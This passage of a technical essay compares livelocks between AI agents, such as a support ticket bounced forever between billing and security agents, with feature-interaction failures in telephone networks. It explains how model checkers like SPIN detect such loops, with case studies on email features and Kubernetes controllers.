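Redirects are a good example. Suppose an old title redirects readers to page A, and an editor renames page A to B. A bot updates the redirect to point straight to B. A year later someone changes the name back to A, and another bot points the redirect to A again. This restores an exact earlier version, so the statistics show one bot reverting another, even though both edits were correct and necessary.

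The redirect's text had returned to an earlier version, but the system was in a new state because the page it points to had been renamed in the meantime. Geiger and Halfaker could tell the difference only because they knew what the bots were for. Repetition is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a livelock without some knowledge of the task.

### Loops in failure counts and bug reports

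Rates from broader surveys of agent failures are hard to use because the surveys tend to put several problems under one heading. Some of what they call looping involves only one agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* counts any three identical tool calls in a row as a livelock. In one of its four tasks, an agent had to work out an average profit from a file. It found the right answer within a few turns, then reread the file and recalculated the same figure until it reached the ten-turn limit. This is a real fault, but the criterion could also include harmless behaviour, such as an agent checking three times whether a long job has finished.

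Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), at Berkeley, sorted failures from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 categories. "Step repetition", in which agents needlessly redo completed steps, makes up 15.7% of the failures. Another 12.4% are "unaware of termination conditions", in which agents don't recognise when they should stop. The 14 shares add up to 100% of the recorded failures, so they don't measure how many runs succeed or end in loops. The categories also don't distinguish an agent that repeats itself from two agents that return a task to each other, and a run with repeated steps may still finish its task.

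A newer taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), goes further and argues that step repetition does not arise when each agent keeps its own context. This may be true of agents that redo work because they have lost track of a shared conversation, but it can't be true of ping-pong failures in general. A billing agent and a security agent could keep separate records and still send the same ticket back and forth forever.

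Bug reports give a rough upper limit on how common infinite loops are among reported problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* sorts 944 closed reports from 21 projects by the main problem in each. The largest category, orchestration and execution, makes up 22% of the reports and contains ten types of problem, including infinite loops. Its two most common types are faulty handoffs, with 62 reports, and wrong execution order, with 40, so infinite loops account for at most 40 reports, or about 4% of the total. The true share of livelocks could be higher or lower. Some of the infinite loops probably come from a missing stop condition in the code, while some livelocks may be counted as faulty handoffs. Users may also never report a loop if a turn limit ends it quickly.

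Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 potentially endless loops in 47 of them. The scan shows where a loop could occur, but not how often one does. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed agents, including runaway loops, unlimited retries and overspent budgets.

None of these counts includes the number of tasks the agents handled, so they don't give a rate for deployed systems. Companies that run agents on a large scale could calculate one from their own logs. To count livelocks separately, they would also have to record when something relevant to the task last changed and whether any agent could still have moved the task forward. Most turn limits record neither. When a limit ends a run, the log entry is the same whether two agents were passing a ticket back and forth, one agent was repeating a tool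 call, or the task needed more time.

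## What did telephone engineers learn about features that fail only in combination?

The telephone network is a well-studied precedent for systems whose parts work alone but fail together. AT&T's 1ESS, the first public telephone exchange run by a stored program, dates from 1965. From then on, a telephone company could offer new services by adding software to the exchange, and engineers call each such addition a feature. Call forwarding sends a subscriber's incoming calls to another number, call waiting signals a second call during the first, and call screening blocks calls to or from listed numbers.

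Different developers usually wrote these features at different times and tested each one in isolation. Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. If a new call arrives while the subscriber is on the phone, call waiting should play a tone and forwarding should send the call elsewhere. Only one of these can happen, so the other feature fails.

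For a long time, experienced designers caught such clashes by hand. As Reiff-Marganiec (2002) explains in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, there were few features, and the company that built the exchange had usually written most of them. Then customers began to expect more features, and deregulation brought in competing suppliers who kept their code private. The software in older exchanges had also grown for years or decades, often with poor documentation. Bowen and colleagues introduced the term "feature interaction problem" in 1989, and researchers held a series of workshops on it from 1992. Ten years later, Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, still called it a serious obstacle to adding features to telephone exchanges.

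### When do two features interact?

Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, a review of the field, give a formal definition. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the requirements for features F₁ and F₂. Write F ⊨ φ for "F satisfies φ", and F₁ ⊕ F₂ for the two features running together. Suppose each feature meets its own requirement:

F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂.

Two features, F₁ and F₂, interact if their combination, F₁ ⊕ F₂, violates at least one of their requirements, φ₁ and φ₂.

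Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, define an interaction much more broadly, as any case in which a feature behaves differently because another is present. They accept that this makes features interact by definition, since a feature's purpose is to change how something else behaves. Call waiting, for example, exists to stop a busy line from giving callers a busy tone.

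Many interactions are therefore deliberate, and some are very useful. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, complains that most of the literature assumes all interactions are bad. One of Zave's counterexamples is a doctor who phones patients from home. An identification feature shows the patient the doctor's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back after the doctor has gone out, a "find me" feature on the professional number locates the doctor, a result neither feature could achieve alone.

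It may be impossible to tell from the settings whether an interaction is good. Suppose Alice forwards calls to Bob, and Bob forwards calls to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk today, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice has borrowed his office, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone, even though the settings are the same.

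### Forwarding into trouble

In Zave's simplest example of a bad feature interaction, Bob forwards all calls to Carol, who has turned on do-not-disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because the network does not apply do-not-disturb to forwarded calls.

Suppose call forwarding must send Bob's calls to Carol's number, and do-not-disturb must keep Carol's phone from ringing. Each feature meets its requirement alone, but when both are on, a forwarded call makes Carol's phone ring. A better design would satisfy both requirements by forwarding the call and then applying do-not-disturb to it. But if forwarding were required to make Carol's phone ring, no design could satisfy both, and somebody would have to decide whose feature takes priority. Engineers therefore need to know exactly what forwarding is supposed to achieve, which informal descriptions often leave unclear. Bredereke's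 *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* gives a similar example, in which B forwards calls to C, and C blocks calls from A. If A calls B, whether the call should reach C depends on whether A or B counts as the caller.

In an example that Au and Atlee analyse, two subscribers forward their calls to each other. A call to A then goes like this:

A's line forwards it to B → B's line forwards it to A → A's line forwards it to B → …

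No phone ever rings. This is a ping-pong failure, but the formal definition misses it if φ₁ and φ₂ are the only requirements, because both features meet them. A's feature forwards every call for A to B, as it should, and B's feature also does what it should. The loop violates a requirement of the basic telephone service, that a call eventually leads to ringing, a busy tone or an announcement. Calder and colleagues allow for this by giving the basic service its own requirements, which must still hold when features are added. Similarly, the circulating ticket violates only the company's requirement that tickets eventually close.

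One person can create a loop too. In another of Zave's examples, Alice's office number forwards to a mobility service, which forwards each call to wherever Alice is. This works while Alice is away from the office, and a test run then would pass. When she is in the office, the service sends the call to her office number, which forwards it back to the service.

Features can also livelock without passing anything back and forth. Zave describes a feature that waits until two busy people are both free and then tries to call them both. If it fails, it tries again after a short delay. Alice and Bob might each activate this feature to reach the other. The two copies then act at about the same time, so neither reaches both phones, and both retry at about the same time. This can continue indefinitely, although both phones are idle between attempts.

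### A benchmark, and too many combinations

By the early 1990s researchers had many proposed solutions and needed a common set of problems to compare them on. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), most of them at the research company Bellcore, supplied one in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*. They grouped the examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Au and Atlee summarise the causes as follows, and examples of each are easy to find:

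- Violated assumptions. A feature that screens outgoing calls assumes that the number someone dials is the number they reach. If they dial B and B forwards the call to a blocked number, they get through.
- Limited support from the network. A telephone keypad has few keys, so "#" can be a command to a voicemail system and also tell a credit-card calling feature to end the call and start another.
- Problems inherent in distributed systems. Two callback features on different lines can collide because each acts without knowing what the other is about to do.

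The benchmark also sorts examples by the number of subscribers and network components involved. Only five of its 22 numbered examples involve one subscriber and one component, while eight involve several of both. A tester working with a single telephone line would miss many of the 22.

Au and Atlee described features as state machines and had a program explore the states they could reach together. The program found 11 of the 23 interactions in the benchmark (one numbered example contains two), and they expected it to find four more once it was finished. It detected the forwarding loop because many normal stages of a call had become unreachable. It missed a callback race like Alice and Bob's because their model left out how long things take. The other seven interactions involved services or features their notation could not describe.

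Eleven out of 23 is a fair result for an early tool, but the number of combinations is a bigger difficulty. If a subscriber can have any subset of 25 features, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 combinations. For a call between two subscribers, there are about 10¹⁵, the square of that number.

Checking features in pairs is much more manageable. With 25 features, that means 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs of different features, plus 25 pairs of a feature with another copy of itself, such as forwarding with forwarding. But some failures need three participants. In BAD GADGET, the three-network routing example, if any one network always goes direct, the other two settle, so checking the policies two at a time would find nothing wrong.

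Even a single pair of features can take a lot of computation to explore. In one of Au and Atlee's models, a group of calls had about 200 transitions with three-way calling alone and 1,000 with call waiting alone, but over 5,000 when one user had three-way calling and another had call waiting. The features hardly affected each other, so their steps could occur in almost any order, and the program had to consider every order.

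### Comparing requirements directly

*Feature Specification and Automatic Conflict Detection* (Felty and Namjoshi, 2000) describes FIX, a tool that looks for contradictions between the requirements of two features without modelling the telephone exchange. An engineer writes each requirement in temporal logic, a notation for stating that something always holds, eventually happens, or holds until something else happens. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that satisfies both features' requirements.

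It is surprisingly hard to say what a contradiction is. Consider two requirements:

- Whenever a calls b, they are eventually connected, unless a hangs up.
- Whenever a calls b, the call is eventually forwarded to c, unless a hangs up.

These two features plainly conflict, but Felty and Namjoshi go through four definitions to reach one that detects the conflict. They first say that two features conflict if no sequence of events satisfies both requirements. But both requirements hold trivially if a never calls b, so they consider only sequences in which both features keep becoming applicable. The requirements are still compatible, because b's line could connect the call and forward it later. To exclude this, they add axioms about how telephones work, including one that the same call cannot be both connected and forwarded. That leaves sequences in which a always hangs up before the call is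 connected or forwarded. When they exclude these too, no sequence remains and FIX reports a conflict.

Felty and Namjoshi applied FIX to ten features from the standards of Telcordia (formerly Bellcore), with about 45 axioms. Their results table shows at least one conflict in 27 of the 45 pairs of features. Anonymous call rejection, which turns away callers who hide their number, conflicted with eight of the other nine features. For example, if an anonymous call arrives while the subscriber is busy, anonymous call rejection requires a rejection announcement, but another feature requires forwarding. Felty and Namjoshi would give precedence to rejection. FIX found most of the interactions that the standards mention, and some new ones.

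A reported conflict is conclusive if the axioms are right, but a check that reports no conflict may have missed one, because the axioms are too weak or the conflict needs more subscribers than the check included. For example, a check can miss mutual forwarding. Felty and Namjoshi checked each feature against the nine others but not against itself. Even if they had paired forwarding with forwarding, the bare requirements would have been consistent, since an endless loop satisfies both. Somebody would first have to add the requirement that every call eventually stops being forwarded.

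Checking one pair of features took an average of 20 minutes on a machine of the time. At that speed, 300 pairs would take about four days. All 33 million combinations would take more than 1,200 years, even if checking 20 features together took no longer than checking two.

### Priorities, chains and negotiation

Once engineers have found a conflict, one simple way to resolve it is with a precedence list. If a subscriber has several features for a busy line, such as forwarding and voicemail, the exchange applies only the highest-priority feature that is switched on. This prevents the features from acting at the same time, but it makes the description of each feature on its own slightly wrong, because voicemail, for example, no longer answers every call to a busy line.

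Somebody also has to maintain the list. Calder and colleagues describe designs in which a central program, the feature manager, checks tables showing which pairs of features may be active together. Adding a feature to the tables requires information about all the existing ones, which competing suppliers may not provide.

A more basic limitation of precedence lists is that they cannot stop a livelock such as mutual forwarding. They choose between features that respond to the same event, but in mutual forwarding only one feature acts at a time, so the list never applies. For the same reason, a rule that security outranks billing would not stop the ticket from circulating as long as only the agent holding it can act.

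Jackson and Zave's Distributed Feature Composition, which Zave recommends, restricts how features can fit together. The network sends each call through a chain of features, and their order matters because each one can change, block or redirect the call before the next receives it. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (Lesaint, Mehta and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a subscriber with do-not-disturb and call logging. Both features work if logging comes first, but if do-not-disturb comes first, it blocks the call and the log never records it.

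In this system, the provider publishes a catalogue of features with rules such as "logging must come before do-not-disturb" or "these two cannot be used together". Subscribers choose features and may add preferences about their order. A program can quickly check whether some order satisfies all the rules, because one exists exactly when the rules contain no cycle (such as X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X). If there is a cycle, the subscriber has to give up a feature or a preference, and Lesaint and colleagues prove that finding the best compromise is NP-hard.

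Ordering features in a chain works well for one subscriber's features, as long as designers have worked out the right rules and the network supports such chains. But each subscriber has a separate chain, and a forwarded call moves into the chain of its new destination. If subscribers A and B only forward to each other, each chain contains a single feature and is consistent, so rules about the order within a chain can't detect the loop between them.

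Griffeth and Velthuijsen, in *A Negotation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment*, propose that programs representing the subscribers negotiate while a call is being set up. Suppose Frank is visiting Kate and has forwarded calls to Kate's line, which asks every caller for a key code. Olga calls Frank, and the negotiation goes like this:

1. Olga's program proposes a call between Olga and Frank.
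2. Frank's program replies with a more specific proposal, to connect Olga to Kate's line.
3. Kate's program cannot accept a connection without the code. It uses a hierarchy of goals to work out that the purpose is for Olga to talk to Frank, and looks for another way to achieve this. It proposes asking Olga for the code and then connecting the call.
4. Olga's program accepts, and the call goes through if Olga knows the code.

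The outcome can depend on what people want. If Kate uses the code only to avoid unwanted callers, and doesn't mind who else uses the line, her program can let Olga reach Frank without the code. A precedence list based only on which features are active could not make this distinction.

Negotiation can remedy ping-pong failures, but it can also cause them, because two programs might exchange proposals and counter-proposals forever. Partly for this reason, Griffeth and Velthuijsen pass all proposals through a mediator. Their programs also make only counter-proposals that they have not already explored, so they must eventually agree or run out of options.

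They say the method finds an agreement that achieves the caller's goal whenever one exists. If none exists, as would happen with billing and security, somebody has to relax a constraint, and they leave how to do that to future research. Still, a failed negotiation is better than an endless loop, because it stops and a person can find out why it failed.

Negotiation was also difficult to introduce into existing telephone networks, where features had almost no way to communicate. Many run-time methods ended the call when they found a conflict. Calder and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this because a single call is cheap, losing one is at most annoying, and a complicated resolution might confuse the people on the line.

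Their verdict on a decade of research is mixed. They say the pessimistic answer is that the problem was still unresolved, and that most tests used interactions researchers already knew about. The experiments were generally small, though one exception was the model checking of call-processing software in Lucent's PathStar server. But they also think formal methods had greatly improved engineers' understanding of the problem, and they suspect companies were using some of the results without publishing the fact.

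### When subscribers write the features

Internet telephony made several of these remedies harder to apply. Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, point out that subscribers could now program their own features and upload them to a server. A reasonably experienced programmer could write a simple one in a few hours, perhaps without thinking about anyone else's. Features could also run on equipment belonging to organisations that competed or did not know of each other. Engineers could not describe every feature in advance, so they could not write a complete precedence list or compare every pair.

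Lennox and Schulzrinne distinguish cooperative interactions, in which everyone wants the call to succeed, from adversarial ones, in which someone tries to defeat another person's feature. In a cooperative example, a server rings all of a person's devices and connects the call to whichever answers first. If one device forwards its calls to voicemail, the voicemail system answers before the person can, even if they are sitting beside another device. In an adversarial example, a blocked caller gets around the block by taking a new address, which costs almost nothing on the internet.

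One proposal for cooperative interactions is to let callers state what they want with an instruction such as "do not forward" or "no voicemail", although this works only if the receiving equipment recognises it. For adversarial interactions, the proposal is reliable proof of the caller's identity. Another proposal is for services that place test calls to a subscriber under various conditions. This would test features in the network where they run, which improves on testing them alone, but it would cover only conditions that the tester has thought of.

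### How far are agents like features?

The comparison with AI agents is quite direct in network management, where such agents now control shared equipment. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, observe that the agents' independent decisions can contradict each other, and they attribute such conflicts to missing coordination. For workflows in general, the parts correspond roughly as follows:

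| Telephone network | Agent workflow |
|---|---|
| Feature, such as call forwarding | Agent, such as the billing agent |
| Subscriber's setting, such as "forward to B" | Agent's instruction, such as "hand locked accounts to security" |
| Call | Task, such as a ticket |

Telephone features and AI agents are most alike in how loops arise. In mutual forwarding, two copies of the same correct software form a loop only because of their settings. Similarly, two agents running on the same language model can get stuck purely because of their instructions. Anyone who edits an instruction can therefore create a livelock without changing the software, just as a subscriber can by changing a forwarding number. Because instructions change, checking last month's version reveals little about whether today's will cause a livelock. People who write instructions for agents are in much the same position as the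 amateur feature designers who worried Lennox and Schulzrinne.

The analogy is weaker between a call and an agent's task. Forwarding changes little about a call except its destination, but an agent may edit the task or add to its history before passing it on. This makes a loop between agents harder to recognise, but also more likely to end by itself. Abandoning a task also usually does more harm than dropping a call, because a caller can redial, while a customer whose ticket is dropped still has a locked account and a disputed charge.

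FIX also relies on exact statements of what each feature must do, and telephone standards provided a good basis for them. But an agent's instructions are often in ordinary language, and a language model may not follow them reliably. The first step of the formal definition is to establish that each agent meets its own requirement, and even that may be uncertain.

In some ways, though, agent developers have an easier job than telephone engineers did. One company often owns the whole workflow, so its developers can read all the instructions together and decide which handoffs to allow. They lose this advantage when their agents work with another company's agents. Language-model agents can also explain their goals to each other, which telephone features could not do, so negotiation should be much easier to set up. But the agents would still need something like Griffeth and Velthuijsen's mediator,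 because they could otherwise negotiate indefinitely.

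## How does a model checker find a livelock before the system runs?

The billing and security workflow is small enough to list every state. An open ticket has one of two holders, and the account may or may not be locked and may or may not have an open dispute. That makes eight states, and "closed" is a ninth. The agents' policies are deterministic, so every state has exactly one successor.

| State | Holder | Locked | Disputed | Next state |
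|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | yes | yes | 5 |
| 2 | billing | yes | no | 6 |
| 3 | billing | no | yes | closed |
| 4 | billing | no | no | closed |
| 5 | security | yes | yes | 1 |
| 6 | security | yes | no | closed |
| 7 | security | no | yes | 3 |
| 8 | security | no | no | closed |

A closed ticket stays closed. From six of the eight open states, the ticket closes within two steps. The other two, states 1 and 5, form a livelock because they lead only to each other.

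A model checker searches systems that are too large to search by hand. An engineer gives it a property to check and a model, meaning a description of the system's states and the steps between them, not a language model. The checker follows every possible step from the starting states. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, a trace that shows how the violation happens. If it runs out of states without finding one, the property holds on every run of the model, including runs with timings that no tester would think to try.

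Deadlocks are easier to find than livelocks. Godefroid and Holzmann (1993), in *On the Verification of Temporal Properties*, explain that a safety check only has to search for reachable bad states, while a liveness check must also search for reachable bad cycles. In the table, the fault is that states 1 and 5 form a loop with no way out. Neither state is bad in itself, since a locked, disputed ticket has to be somewhere.

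### Writing the requirement as a formula

The checker needs the requirement in a precise notation. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which describes a single infinite trace with a few operators:

- □p ("always p"): p holds now and in every later state.
- ◇p ("eventually p"): p holds now or in some later state.
- ○p ("next p"): p holds in the next state.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

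The company's requirement is □(open → ◇closed), which means that whenever the ticket is open, it is later closed. The □ ("always") matters if the ticket can reopen, because it applies the requirement again each time.

The system meets the requirement if every one of its traces does. A system with choices can have infinitely many traces, so the checker can't examine them one at a time. It looks for a single trace that satisfies the opposite formula:

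◇(open ∧ □¬closed)

This means that at some point the ticket is open and it never closes afterwards. The checker turns this formula into a small machine, called a Büchi automaton, that reads a trace one state at a time. For this formula, the machine has two states of its own, which we can call "waiting" and "committed":

- While waiting, it can read anything and keep waiting. If the ticket is open, it can also move to "committed".
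- Once committed, it can continue only while the ticket stays open. If the ticket closes, it has no move left and that attempt fails.

A trace violates the requirement exactly when the automaton can read all of it and be in the "committed" state infinitely often. In the worst case, such an automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but Godefroid and Holzmann note that most formulas in practice are short.

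### Searching for a bad cycle

The checker now runs the workflow and the automaton side by side, so each state of the search is a pair, such as "state 1, waiting". Because there are at most 9 × 2 = 18 pairs, any infinite violation must return to some committed pair. The checker can therefore find violations by searching a finite graph for a reachable committed pair that lies on a cycle.

SPIN, the model checker used in most of the studies below, looks for livelocks with two nested depth-first searches. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try another. The first search explores the graph. Whenever it has explored everything reachable from a committed pair and is about to back out of it, a second search starts from that pair and looks for a path back to it.

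Suppose the ticket starts in state 1, and the first search tries "waiting" before "committed" where both are possible. It visits these pairs:

(1, waiting) → (5, waiting) → (1, committed) → (5, committed)

The only step from (5, committed) leads to (1, committed), which the first search has already visited. The first search is therefore finished with (5, committed), and the second search starts there. The second search steps to (1, committed) and then back to (5, committed), so the checker reports a cycle.

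Each of the two searches visits a pair at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Schwoon and Esparza, in *A Note on On-The-Fly Verification Algorithms*, explain that the basic method needs just two extra bits of memory per pair, one for each search. The checker can also build the graph as it searches and stop at the first bad cycle, perhaps long before it has seen every state. However, the counterexamples tend to be rather long.

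For the ticket, the counterexample is two handoffs that repeat forever. Unlike a log of past handoffs, it proves that the ticket will never close, and it shows which two rules are responsible.

### Choosing what counts as progress

SPIN can also look for livelocks without the engineer writing a formula. The engineer labels the places in the model where something useful happens, and SPIN searches for a non-progress cycle, which is a cycle that passes through none of them. The *progress* page in the manual for Promela, SPIN's modelling language, suggests labelling points such as the receipt of valid data. SPIN then looks for a trace that satisfies ◇□np, where np means that no part of the system is at a labelled point. Such a trace eventually stops making progress and never starts again.

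In the ticket workflow, we might label settling a dispute, unlocking an account and closing a ticket as progress. The loop between states 1 and 5 contains none of these steps, so SPIN would report it. If we also labelled handoffs as progress, because sending a ticket to the right specialist seems useful, SPIN would not report the loop.

The labels therefore express a judgment about what the work is for, and the checker can't test whether that judgment is right. Choosing them is easy for a ticket, but for two agents revising a document, someone would have to decide which revisions count as progress, which again raises the problem of telling a slow review from a livelock. Engineers can also use the labels to suppress reports of known problems they don't care about. For example, if they label message loss as "progress", SPIN will stop reporting runs in which the network loses messages forever.

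### When the way out is optional

A loop is harder to judge when an agent may leave it but doesn't have to. Suppose the company lets security either return a locked, disputed ticket to billing, as before, or send it to a supervisor, who closes it. State 5 now has two successors, state 1 and "closed".

The model checker still reports the loop, because security is free to return the ticket every time. An engineer who finds this unrealistic can add a fairness assumption, which tells the checker to ignore certain runs. There are two common strengths:

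- Weak fairness ignores runs in which something could happen at every moment from some point on, yet never does.
- Strong fairness also ignores runs in which something becomes possible again and again, with interruptions, yet never happens.

Strong fairness changes the verdict here, but weak fairness doesn't. Escalation is possible only while security holds the ticket, which is every second state, so it is never continuously possible. If the supervisor can instead step in no matter who holds the ticket, weak fairness is enough.

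| Workflow | No fairness assumption | Weak fairness | Strong fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way out | loops forever | loops forever | loops forever |
| Security may escalate on its turn | may loop forever | may loop forever | closes |
| Supervisor may step in at any time | may loop forever | closes | closes |

Godefroid and Holzmann show the same reversal in Dekker's algorithm, a classic method for letting two processes take turns in a critical section. Their model has 101 states and 202 transitions. They check that if the first process requests entry, it eventually enters. The check fails because the first process might request entry and then never run again while the second stays in a waiting loop. The requirement holds once they assume that both processes keep taking steps.

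That assumption is reasonable for two processors that each run at their own speed, but Godefroid and Holzmann think fairness assumptions are often a bad idea. An assumption that is too strong excludes real errors along with the unrealistic runs. The proof also depends on the assumption, so a change to the system's scheduler can invalidate the result even if the program stays the same. In principle, the engineer should prove that the assumption is true, but Godefroid and Holzmann say this is often impossible.

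The problem is worse for the escalating agent, because a scheduler can guarantee that every process gets a turn but doesn't control which option an agent picks on its turn. Assuming that security will eventually escalate is nearly the same as assuming that the ticket will close, and it is unclear whether anything justifies that assumption for a language model. It is safer to require escalation, for example the second time security sees the same ticket, so that the proof needs no fairness assumption about the agent's choices.

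### Checking real telephone code

The ticket model took a few minutes to write because the agents' rules fit in a paragraph. Real software is much larger, and a model written by hand may not match it. At Lucent, Gerard Holzmann, who created SPIN, and Margaret Smith instead extracted the model from the program itself. Their tool, FeaVer, checked about 80 properties of about 1,600 lines of call-processing code from the PathStar server. Calder and colleagues noted this work as the exception among the field's mostly small experiments.

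FeaVer uses a table to translate each kind of statement in the C code into a model. Engineers keep the statements that affect how a call proceeds and drop those irrelevant to the properties being checked. If a condition depends on dropped data, the model can take either branch. The model can then do things that the real program can't, so somebody has to compare each reported error with the code. As long as the dropped statements really are irrelevant, the model keeps all the behaviour that matters to the properties.

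The table also made it practical to repeat the checks, because when the programmers changed the code, FeaVer could extract a new model without anyone rewriting the model by hand. In *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000), Holzmann and Smith say that error reports typically arrived within minutes, as traces through the C code. They considered the tool's main strength to be finding unwanted interactions between features early, because ordinary testing is notoriously bad at this.

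Calder and Miller (2006), in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, wrote their own model of a basic telephone service with several added features. Their method runs the features together in the model, whereas FIX compared only the features' requirements. They add two features at a time and check whether each still has its expected properties.

The researchers soon had too many states to check, and too many cases, because each property has a separate version for each combination of subscribers. They reduced the number of states in each model and used scripts to set up and run the checks. They also used symmetry and bisimulation to avoid repeating work. By symmetry, a result for subscriber 1 forwarding to subscriber 2 also holds for subscriber 2 forwarding to subscriber 3. Two models are bisimilar if each can match every step the other makes, so a result for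 one carries over to the other. They report that this let them analyze feature interactions more extensively than others in the field had.

### Eight interactions in email

The numbers are easier to see in Calder and Miller's earlier study, *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email* (2003). Its model has a mail server and a handful of clients, which may encrypt, decrypt, filter, forward or automatically answer messages.

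The pairwise checks found eight interactions, three between features of the same user and five between features of different users. One is a ping-pong failure in which two clients forward their mail to each other. It breaks the requirement that a client who receives forwarded mail can get a message addressed to somebody else. With mutual forwarding this presumably never happens, because each message is sent on again before it arrives. The checker therefore found the loop by detecting that an event had become impossible, without needing to search for a cycle. Au and Atlee's program found its forwarding loop in a similar way, through unreachable stages of a call.

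Liveness properties took the most computation to check. With three clients and no added features, checking that messages reach only their intended recipients took 2 seconds and about 83,000 states. Checking that every message eventually arrives took 44 seconds and about 980,000 states. The automatic-reply requirement, also a liveness property, took over five minutes and 2.5 million states. Some of the difference comes from other details of the models, but Calder and Miller assume weak fairness only for liveness properties, because that assumption enlarges the search.

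They had to leave out a lot to keep the model this small. They first used realistic email addresses, but these made the number of states very large without improving the analysis, so they replaced them with single digits. They reduced the body of each message to one bit, which recorded whether it was encrypted. They treated some sequences of steps as one indivisible step, so the checker didn't explore what other clients might do in between. They also used partial-order reduction, which recognises when two steps don't affect each other and avoids exploring both orders where the order can't affect the property being checked. After removing duplicates, they had 111 configurations, which an ordinary PC could check overnight.

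They also had to adjust one requirement. An automatic reply may never go out if the network is always full, so they accept runs in which the network stays blocked. This is sensible because the reply feature isn't at fault, but the result now shows only that every message gets a reply unless the network stays blocked.

Li and colleagues also studied email features. They started with 26 interactions that Robert Hall had found by hand and detected 16 of them automatically. Of the other ten, two were too simple to appear in their models, and two involved human ideas, such as rudeness, that they couldn't easily turn into formulas. The rest needed a more expressive logic or a differently designed remailer.

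Checking the requirement that mail must not circulate forever uncovered several loops. A user can forward messages back to the same account, or to a pseudonym at an anonymous remailer, which sends them back to the user. A user can also forward mail to someone who doesn't exist. The mail host then replies with an error message, which is forwarded to the same missing user and produces another error message, longer than the last.

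The messages in the third loop keep growing, so the real system never returns to an earlier state. The model is finite and can't record unlimited growth, so the loop appears in it as an ordinary cycle. Some language-model agents add to a shared record at every handoff, and leaving that record out of the model would similarly make their ping-pong visible. But the model would then miss cases where the growing record changes an agent's decision.

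### Controllers that evict and replace each other's work

A more recent study, *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the case of agents set up by different teams. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, has several controllers, each of which repeatedly compares the cluster with its own goal and makes changes. *Kivi* models six of these controllers and uses SPIN to check how they behave together. The controllers act on shared objects but have no agreed goal for the cluster as a whole.

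One of their cases involves three controllers and ten pods, the small units of software that Kubernetes places on machines. The scheduler tries to spread the pods evenly, but treats this as a preference and also favours certain machines. The descheduler, which removes badly placed pods, treats the even spread as a strict rule. The cluster then repeats this cycle:

1. The descheduler evicts pods because the spread is uneven.
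2. The deployment controller sees that pods are missing and creates replacements.
3. The scheduler places the replacements in much the same way as before.

This is a ping-pong failure in which a change to the cluster goes back and forth. The smallest version of this loop has three machines and six pods. Another loop in the study needs only one machine and one pod. The pod's settings require it to run on that machine, but the machine's settings keep it off.

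Kivi checks for such loops by watching a few relevant variables and raising an alarm if, say, eviction and placement alternate three times in a row. It does this instead of using SPIN's standard cycle search, which detects a loop only when every variable in the model has returned to an earlier value. Liu and colleagues found that search too slow and unnecessarily strict. Kivi's check may flag a cycle that would have ended by itself, but they accept this because they think an operator would want to know about three rounds of eviction even if there was no fourth. In effect, they replace a liveness property with a bound, as a turn limit does, but apply it before the cluster runs.

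They also limit the size of the clusters they check, on the hypothesis that any set of configurations that can fail can do so in a small cluster. In eight cases based on real failures, three machines and six pods were always enough to show the failure. They doubled these findings to get a general limit of six machines, with six pods for each. Kivi starts with the smallest cluster and works up through every combination. It checked most cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes. Without this method, checking all sizes exceeded the 10,000-second limit at 50 machines or fewer.

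Kivi found the right fault in all eight cases and reported no faults in eight corrected versions. However, the limit on cluster size came from the same eight cases, so these results can't show that it is high enough for others. Liu and colleagues say that Kivi may miss failures that appear only at large scale, and that they had trouble finding more cases because companies rarely publish their configurations. For the cases without random events, including the three-controller loop, the order of events in Kivi's counterexamples exactly matched the logs of a real cluster.

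The study also casts doubt on the idea that nobody is at fault. Earlier discussion of the three-controller loop had focused on working around it by changing the configuration. Liu and colleagues used Kivi's counterexample to find a flaw in the descheduler, which checks each spreading rule separately. If it had checked them together, it would have detected that no placement could satisfy both and left the pods where they were. A second loop occurred because the descheduler counted full machines as available. Each controller may have looked correct to its own developers, but the trace showed how the descheduler could behave better.

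### Too many states, and failures that need three

Every independent part of a system multiplies the number of states. One ticket has nine states, so ten tickets that the same two agents handle have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the tickets don't affect each other, checking one is enough. Some checkers save memory by storing only one or two bits for each state they have visited. Two states can then share the same bits, so the search may skip one of them and miss an error. An engineer has to decide what to leave out of the model, and the check can miss a livelock that depends on an omitted detail.

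Checking two features at a time saves far more work than any of these techniques. Calder and Miller justify it with evidence from a contest between detection tools, which suggested that three features very rarely interact unless two of them already do. Li and colleagues found an exception among much the same email features. Their requirement was that nobody decrypts an encrypted message and then sends it out in readable form. Encryption and decryption together satisfy this requirement, and so do encryption and forwarding. With all three features, a message can arrive encrypted, be decrypted, and then be forwarded in readable form.

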